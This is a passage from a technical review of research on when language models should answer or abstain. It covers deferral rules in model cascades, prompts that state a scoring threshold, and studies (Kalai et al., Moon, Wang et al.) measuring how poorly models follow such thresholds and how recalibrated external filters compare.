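| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 7.1 | 6.0 | 7.3 |

The rules trained on benefit were at most 0.7 points better than the token probabilities, and were worse on SimpleQA. The comparison somewhat favours the token probabilities, because their column shows the best of five scores and the other columns show the best of two. Training on benefit was usually better than training on correctness, as the two-model rule predicts.

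Deferring based on the small model's confidence alone is therefore a reasonable default when the large model is a stronger generalist and can be called fairly often. A learned deferral rule is more likely to be worth the labelled data it needs when either model is a specialist, when many questions are ambiguous, or when the large model can be called only a few times. Fine-tuning the small model for the cascade, as Gatekeeper does, can improve its confidence estimates, but a deferral rule that uses only those estimates still doesn't account for whether the large model would do better.

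Before building anything more complicated, a developer can check whether a threshold on the small model's confidence is enough. Both models answer a few hundred labelled questions, and the developer compares their accuracy within bands of the small model's confidence. If the large model's advantage shrinks steadily as confidence rises, a threshold is likely to be enough. If the advantage is small in the lowest band, calls to the large model there are mostly wasted, and those questions should stay with the small model or go to a person.

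## Models told the scoring rule in the prompt

A developer can also state the scoring rule in the prompt and let the model decide whether to answer. This needs no training, labelled examples or separate filter, but works only if the model compares its chance of being right with the stated threshold. Most models in the studies below made this comparison weakly or not at all, even when researchers could extract a usable confidence signal from them.

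### Stating the threshold

Most benchmarks give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for both a wrong answer and an abstention, so a guess never scores worse than "I don't know". In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026; first released as a 2025 preprint, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue that models learn to bluff from this scoring. They propose "open rubrics", which state the scoring rule beside each question. A right answer earns 1, an abstention earns t and a wrong answer earns 0.

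This is Chow's rule with c = 1 − t, so the model should answer when η is above t. If the scores are rescaled so that an abstention earns 0 and an error earns −t/(1 − t), they match the reward developers use to train abstention at a fixed threshold.

Kalai and colleagues use two OpenAI models on SimpleQA to show that ranking by accuracy can favour a model that makes many more errors. When the prompt stated no scoring rule, o4-mini got 20.6% of questions right and 76.8% wrong, while GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong and abstained on the rest. When the prompt told both models never to abstain, GPT-5-mini was more accurate, at 21.8% against o4-mini's 20.2%.

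They do not consider calibration error a substitute for such scoring. A model that is always right but always states 0% confidence has a calibration error of 100%.

They then tested four frontier models on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions in February 2026. The table shows the average rescaled score, where always abstaining scores 0.

| Model | t = 0.5, rule not stated | t = 0.5, rule stated | t = 0.75, rule stated | t = 0.9, rule stated |
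|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.46 | −0.05 | −1.50 |
| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.18 | −0.31 | −1.34 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.22 | −0.17 | −1.19 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 | −0.20 | −1.01 |

Stating the rule improved every model's score at t = 0.5, and in all cases but one the models abstained more as t rose. They still abstained far too little. At t = 0.9 a wrong answer loses 9 points, so Gemini 3 Pro's score of −1.50 means it got between 17% and 25% of all questions wrong. At least a quarter of the answers it gave were wrong, whereas a model following the rule would be wrong on at most a tenth.

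A simple check helped at every threshold. The model answered twice, judged whether the two answers agreed, and abstained if they did not. At t = 0.5, this raised GPT-5's score from 0.18 to 0.30. Without a stated rule, the same check lowered the accuracy of all four models, so a developer who judges by accuracy would be discouraged from using it.

### What following a threshold requires

A rise in abstention is not proof that a model is following the threshold, because the prompt's mention of abstaining may cause the rise by itself. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, separates three requirements:

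- Abstaining must be an available reply, which the abstention rate reveals.
- The model must apply the threshold to a probability of being right. Moon tests this by changing t, and by supplying the probability.
- The model must have a usable estimate of that probability and act on it, which shows in the questions it chooses to answer.

The main tests cover 12 checkpoints, or saved versions, of small open models from four training recipes: OLMo 3 7B, OLMo 2 7B, Tulu 3 8B and SmolLM3 3B. Moon tested each model after fine-tuning on example responses, after training on preferences between responses, and as finally released. The questions were 500 from TriviaQA and 500 from PopQA, which covers both well-known and obscure subjects. A language model graded the replies, and its grades matched hand-checked labels on 97% of a random sample.

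With Kalai and colleagues' wording at t = 0.75, all 12 checkpoints scored lower than they would have by always abstaining, with rescaled scores from −1.08 to −0.23. When told never to abstain, they answered only 35% to 61% of the questions correctly, so they may have known too little, judged poorly when to abstain, or both.

### The effect of offering "I abstain"

Moon then added one line to the prompt, telling the model to reply with only its answer or with "I abstain". The table gives the percentage of 500 questions on which models abstained with and without this line.

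| Model | Without line: no rule | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 | With line: no rule | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B, released | 12 | 80 | 70 | 68 | 58 | 97 | 97 | 98 |
| OLMo 2 7B, released | 1 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 81 | 95 | 94 | 94 |
| Tulu 3 8B, released | 2 | 8 | 4 | 3 | 23 | 82 | 76 | 78 |
| SmolLM3 3B, released | 5 | 12 | 10 | 8 | 48 | 92 | 93 | 94 |
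| Mean of 12 checkpoints | 4 | 24 | 20 | 19 | 54 | 93 | 91 | 92 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 6 | 40 | 36 | 37 | 90 | 97 | 98 | 98 |
| Qwen3-14B | 7 | 19 | 17 | 19 | 42 | 63 | 66 | 66 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 6 | 17 | 16 | 14 | 18 | 38 | 40 | 41 |

At t = 0.75, the line raised mean abstention across the 12 checkpoints from 20% to 91%. Raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points with the line and by 5.5 points without it, although the rule requires abstention to rise with t.

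An abstention rate of 93% at t = 0.5 can rise by at most 7 points. Four other models abstained on only 38% to 66% of questions with the line, so their rates could have risen much further, but they rose by at most 3.4 points.

Other wording changes also affected abstention more than the threshold did. At t = 0.75, two paraphrases of the rule produced abstention rates of 35% and 10%. A line permitting "I don't know", with no threshold, produced 55%. Asking only for a short reply reduced abstention to 9%, so the effect of the "I abstain" line probably comes from naming the option rather than from restricting the format.

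Testing each question separately is stricter. If a model's belief about a question does not depend on the threshold t, it should never decline at one threshold and answer at a higher one. Without the "I abstain" line, the checkpoints broke this rule on 13.5% of questions on average across five thresholds, and released OLMo 3 did so on 40.1%. Some of these violations may not be failures to apply the threshold, since the stated number could change the model's belief, and small changes in the prompt can change a close decision.

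With the line, reversals occurred on only 0.2% to 7.6% of questions. A model that follows the rule could in principle abstain this steadily if it assigned nearly all its answers less than a 50% chance of being right. Released OLMo 3 would have to do this for 483 of the 500 questions, although it was right on 32% of them when made to answer. Its stated confidence was 90% or higher for 93% of its answers in the full set, which suggests that it did not assign such low probabilities.

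### Supplying the probability

Moon separated using a probability from estimating one by supplying the probability in the prompt. The prompt contained the model's own answer to one of 50 questions, a stated probability that the answer was correct (80%, for example), and the scoring rule. The model then chose between giving the answer and abstaining.

At a stated probability of 80%, a model following the rule gives the answer when the threshold t is 0.5 and abstains when t is 0.9. Moon measured how much the probability of giving the answer fell between these two thresholds for stated probabilities from 60% to 85%, where the correct action changes. Moon then subtracted the fall at 20%, 40% and 95%, where the correct action stays the same. A model that follows the rule exactly scores 1, and one that ignores t scores 0. The 12 checkpoints averaged 0.037.

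The released OLMo 3 had the highest score of the 12, at 0.093. The curves fitted to its responses imply that, for an answer with a stated 80% chance of being right, the model's chance of giving the answer fell only from about 76% to 64% as t rose from 0.5 to 0.9. That chance should have fallen from 100% to 0%.

The test is less clear for Tulu 3 and SmolLM3, because their decisions depended about as much on their own P(True) as on the supplied probability. Replacing the question and answer with a mention of only "a quiz question" raised the average score to 0.182 and the Tulu 3 checkpoints' scores to between 0.30 and 0.51. Part of the difficulty therefore seems to be applying the rule when the prompt contains a specific answer.

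Qwen3-14B and Phi-4 did better when they could see their own answers, scoring 0.46 and 0.31, though on only 20 questions. But in the earlier test with the "I abstain" line, raising t changed their abstention rates by only 3.4 and 2.6 points. Both models could apply a threshold to a probability given in the prompt, but they hardly did so when they had to supply the probability themselves.

### Which questions the models answer

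To test whether the models used the information they had when abstaining, Moon compared the questions each model declined with the same number of questions that had the lowest P(True). Without the "I abstain" line, the checkpoints gave up about 7 more right answers per 100 abstentions than they would have by declining the questions with the lowest P(True) (95% interval 1 to 12).

This result is fragile. The difference ranged from −29 to +19 across checkpoints, and the average fell to about 1 when Moon kept only the questions the model answered identically with and without the rule. When the signal was instead the model's prediction, made before answering, of whether it knew the answer, the average difference changed sign to −6, with an interval that included zero.

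It was also difficult to decide what counts as abstaining. About 8% of replies gave no answer but didn't say so in the first sentence, compared with 13% that openly declined. A grader that searched for phrases such as "I don't know" detected almost no abstentions by OLMo 2, Tulu 3 or SmolLM3, and using it changed some of the study's conclusions about self-assessment.

With the "I abstain" line, the models answered 7% to 9% of questions and were right on 81% to 84% of those, compared with 47% when they had to answer everything. Choosing the same number of questions by P(True) did not clearly improve accuracy. The models' choices of when to answer separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, but how many questions they answered did not depend on t.

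### A threshold applied outside the model

Moon compared the models' own decisions with a filter that releases an answer only when recalibrated P(True) exceeds t. Moon recalibrated P(True) for each fifth of the test questions using isotonic regression fitted on the other four fifths. The table gives averages over the 12 checkpoints. Gain is the reduction in loss per question compared with always abstaining. A perfect filter would release every correct answer and no wrong ones.

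| t | Coverage, "I abstain" line (%) | Coverage, filter (%) | Accuracy, line (%) | Accuracy, filter (%) | Gain, line | Gain, filter | Gain, perfect filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7 | 46 | 82 | 71 | 0.025 | 0.092 | 0.237 |
| 0.75 | 9 | 17 | 84 | 82 | 0.008 | 0.012 | 0.119 |
| 0.9 | 8 | 4 | 81 | 89 | −0.005 | 0.001 | 0.047 |

The filter's coverage cannot rise as t increases, whatever the quality of the confidence, but whether the filter lowers the loss depends on that quality. At t = 0.5, the filter beat the "I abstain" line by 0.067 per question (95% interval 0.049 to 0.082), mainly because it answered far more questions. At t = 0.75, the difference was 0.004 and could be zero. At t = 0.9, it was 0.006, and both methods were within 0.01 of abstaining on every question.

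P(True) had to be recalibrated before it was used as a filter. At t = 0.75, filtering on the raw values did worse than always abstaining by 0.10 per question. For released OLMo 3, a filter fitted on 100 separate labelled questions still did worse than always abstaining at that threshold, but one fitted on 200 did better.

The labels also have to come from questions similar to those being filtered. When Moon fitted the recalibration on TriviaQA and applied it to PopQA at t = 0.75, the filter released 29% of answers and scored 0.066 worse per question than always abstaining. This implies that only about half of the released answers were right. With the datasets swapped, the filter was too cautious but still beat the "I abstain" line by 0.104 at t = 0.5. The choice of labels did not change how answers ranked within each dataset, so the harm came entirely from a misplaced cutoff. Terven and colleagues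 had a similar difficulty when they moved their calibrated filters from TriviaQA to NQ-Open.

### Training models to follow the threshold

Moon also tried to train released OLMo 3 to decide for itself whether to answer, using ordinary fine-tuning on 2,276 TriviaQA questions. For each question and threshold t, the target was the model's answer if its recalibrated P(True) exceeded t, and "I don't know" otherwise. One version was trained on thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9, and another on 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The table compares their coverage, in percent, with that of the external filter they were trained to imitate.

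| t | Trained on two thresholds | Trained on four thresholds | External filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 16.9 | 63.8 | 67.8 |
| 0.5 | 31.5 | 27.2 | 36.4 |
| 0.6 | 3.9 | 18.9 | 26.6 |
| 0.75 | 1.1 | 4.7 | 10.0 |
| 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 1.4 |

The first version answered fewer questions at t = 0.3 than at 0.5, so it had not learned what the threshold means. The second answered fewer questions at each higher threshold up to 0.9 and reversed itself on only 0.1% of questions. It scored better than always abstaining at 0.4 and 0.6, which were not in its training data. It failed the test Moon had set beforehand, mainly because its decisions at an unseen threshold matched the filter for that threshold no better than the filter for a neighbouring one. A model could fail this demanding criterion while still following the threshold by its own beliefs. The second version was trained only once, on 50% more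 examples than the first, so the improvement may not come from the extra thresholds alone.

Both versions remained sensitive to wording. Adding a request to keep the reply to a few words raised coverage at t = 0.75 from 5% or less to about 93%.

Training OLMo 3 to state its recalibrated confidence also failed. In two of three runs, the trained model reported 29% confidence for about 99% of its answers. This lowered the Brier score because the original model had claimed near certainty, but no answer met a confidence threshold of 0.75.

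The same methods worked better on Qwen2.5-7B. Training on two thresholds raised its rescaled score at the unseen t = 0.75 from −0.054 to 0.088, and a threshold on its trained confidence scored 0.074. These figures come from one run and 500 questions. At t = 0.9, 29% of Qwen's training questions had an answer as the target, compared with 3.3% of OLMo 3's. OLMo 3 was therefore trained almost entirely to abstain at that threshold, which likely explains the difference.

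Reinforcement learning has had mixed results with the same task. Mohamadi and colleagues got better results from a separate model for each penalty than from one model that was told the penalty.

### Preference training and overconfidence

On 500 multiple-choice questions, preference training raised overconfidence (average confidence minus accuracy) in all four training recipes, by an average of 0.093. Accuracy barely changed.

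The damage was almost entirely to the scale of the confidence. After temperature scaling at each stage, ECE changed by between −0.015 and 0.006, and AUROC by between −0.016 and 0.007.

Preference training worsened raw ECE, but at t = 0.75 it improved scores under the stated rule in every recipe, most of all for OLMo 3, from −0.79 to −0.28. A developer who used raw ECE to choose between the models before and after preference training would have picked the one that scored lower under the rule. However, ECE was measured on multiple-choice questions and the scores on short answers.

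### Conflicting results on stated stakes

Studies disagree on whether frontier models respond to stated stakes. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, found almost no response. Their test, RiskEval, tells the model that a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses λ points, with λ ranging from 0.1 to 100. The confidence above which a model should answer rather than abstain therefore rises from 0.09 to 0.99. They tested ten models, including Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, on school mathematics, graduate-level science and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions.

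The models kept answering almost everything as the penalty for wrong answers rose, and their stated confidence changed little. Telling them to use that confidence when deciding whether to answer made little difference. On Humanity's Last Exam at penalties of 10 or more, GPT-5-nano's decisions matched its stated confidence on only 19% of questions.

Wang and colleagues then used an external filter to apply the correct threshold to each model's stated confidence. This improved every model's score on the hard questions. GPT-5-nano's average, adjusted for the size of the penalty, rose from −0.688 to −0.004, and Gemini 3 Flash's rose from −0.517 to −0.169. But all ten models still scored below 0, the score for always abstaining. Their ECE on these questions was between 0.47 and 0.85, so the confidence they had failed to use when deciding whether to answer was also badly inflated. The researchers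 did not recalibrate it, though the other filter experiments suggest that doing so would have helped considerably.

Mohamadi and colleagues likewise describe frontier models as "effectively penalty-blind" when the prompt states penalties. Kalai and colleagues, however, found that models abstained more at higher thresholds, and Moon cites two earlier studies with similar results. Moon reports that *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (Wu, Tam and colleagues, 2025) found that frontier models refused more multiple-choice questions as the penalty grew, but not in the way that would maximize their score. *Causal evidence that language models use confidence to drive behaviour* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) found that large models abstained more as the instructed threshold rose, but often at the wrong rate. GPT-4o, for example, abstained on 47% of questions at a threshold of only 10%.

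These studies used different models, questions and prompts, so it is unclear why their results disagree. In all of them, no model reliably set its confidence threshold for answering where the scoring rule required. Kumaran and colleagues also found that a model's confidence predicts whether it abstains, and they showed in one model that the relationship is causal. This fits Moon's finding that models can choose sensibly which questions to answer and still ignore the number stated in the prompt.

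*I-CALM* (2026) tests a related method for models that developers cannot retrain. The prompt asks for the model's confidence, states the payoffs and adds norms of humility and truthfulness. According to Moon, the reward for abstaining affected the models' decisions far more than the penalty for errors did. This appears to conflict with Moon's own results, in which raising t, the reward for abstaining in Kalai and colleagues' wording, did almost nothing. Moon suggests that whether the prompt rewards abstaining at all matters much more than the size of the reward.

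A good score under one stated rule does not show that a model follows thresholds. OLMo 2 32B scored 0.33 at t = 0.75, well above the score for always abstaining, although its abstention rate hardly changed with t. Conversely, the released OLMo 3 abstained on 88% of 200 questions from SimpleQA Verified at the same threshold and got all 24 of its answers wrong. Its score was −0.36, close to GPT-5's −0.31 on the full SimpleQA set.

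Moon tested open models of 3 to 32 billion parameters on short factual questions, and newer models have replaced the frontier systems in the other studies. In three model families, the larger model responded more to t when Moon supplied the probability, so stronger models may do better. Changing how the prompt presents the decision may also help. Wu, Tam and colleagues found that models made better choices when they answered, estimated their confidence and compared expected values in separate steps.
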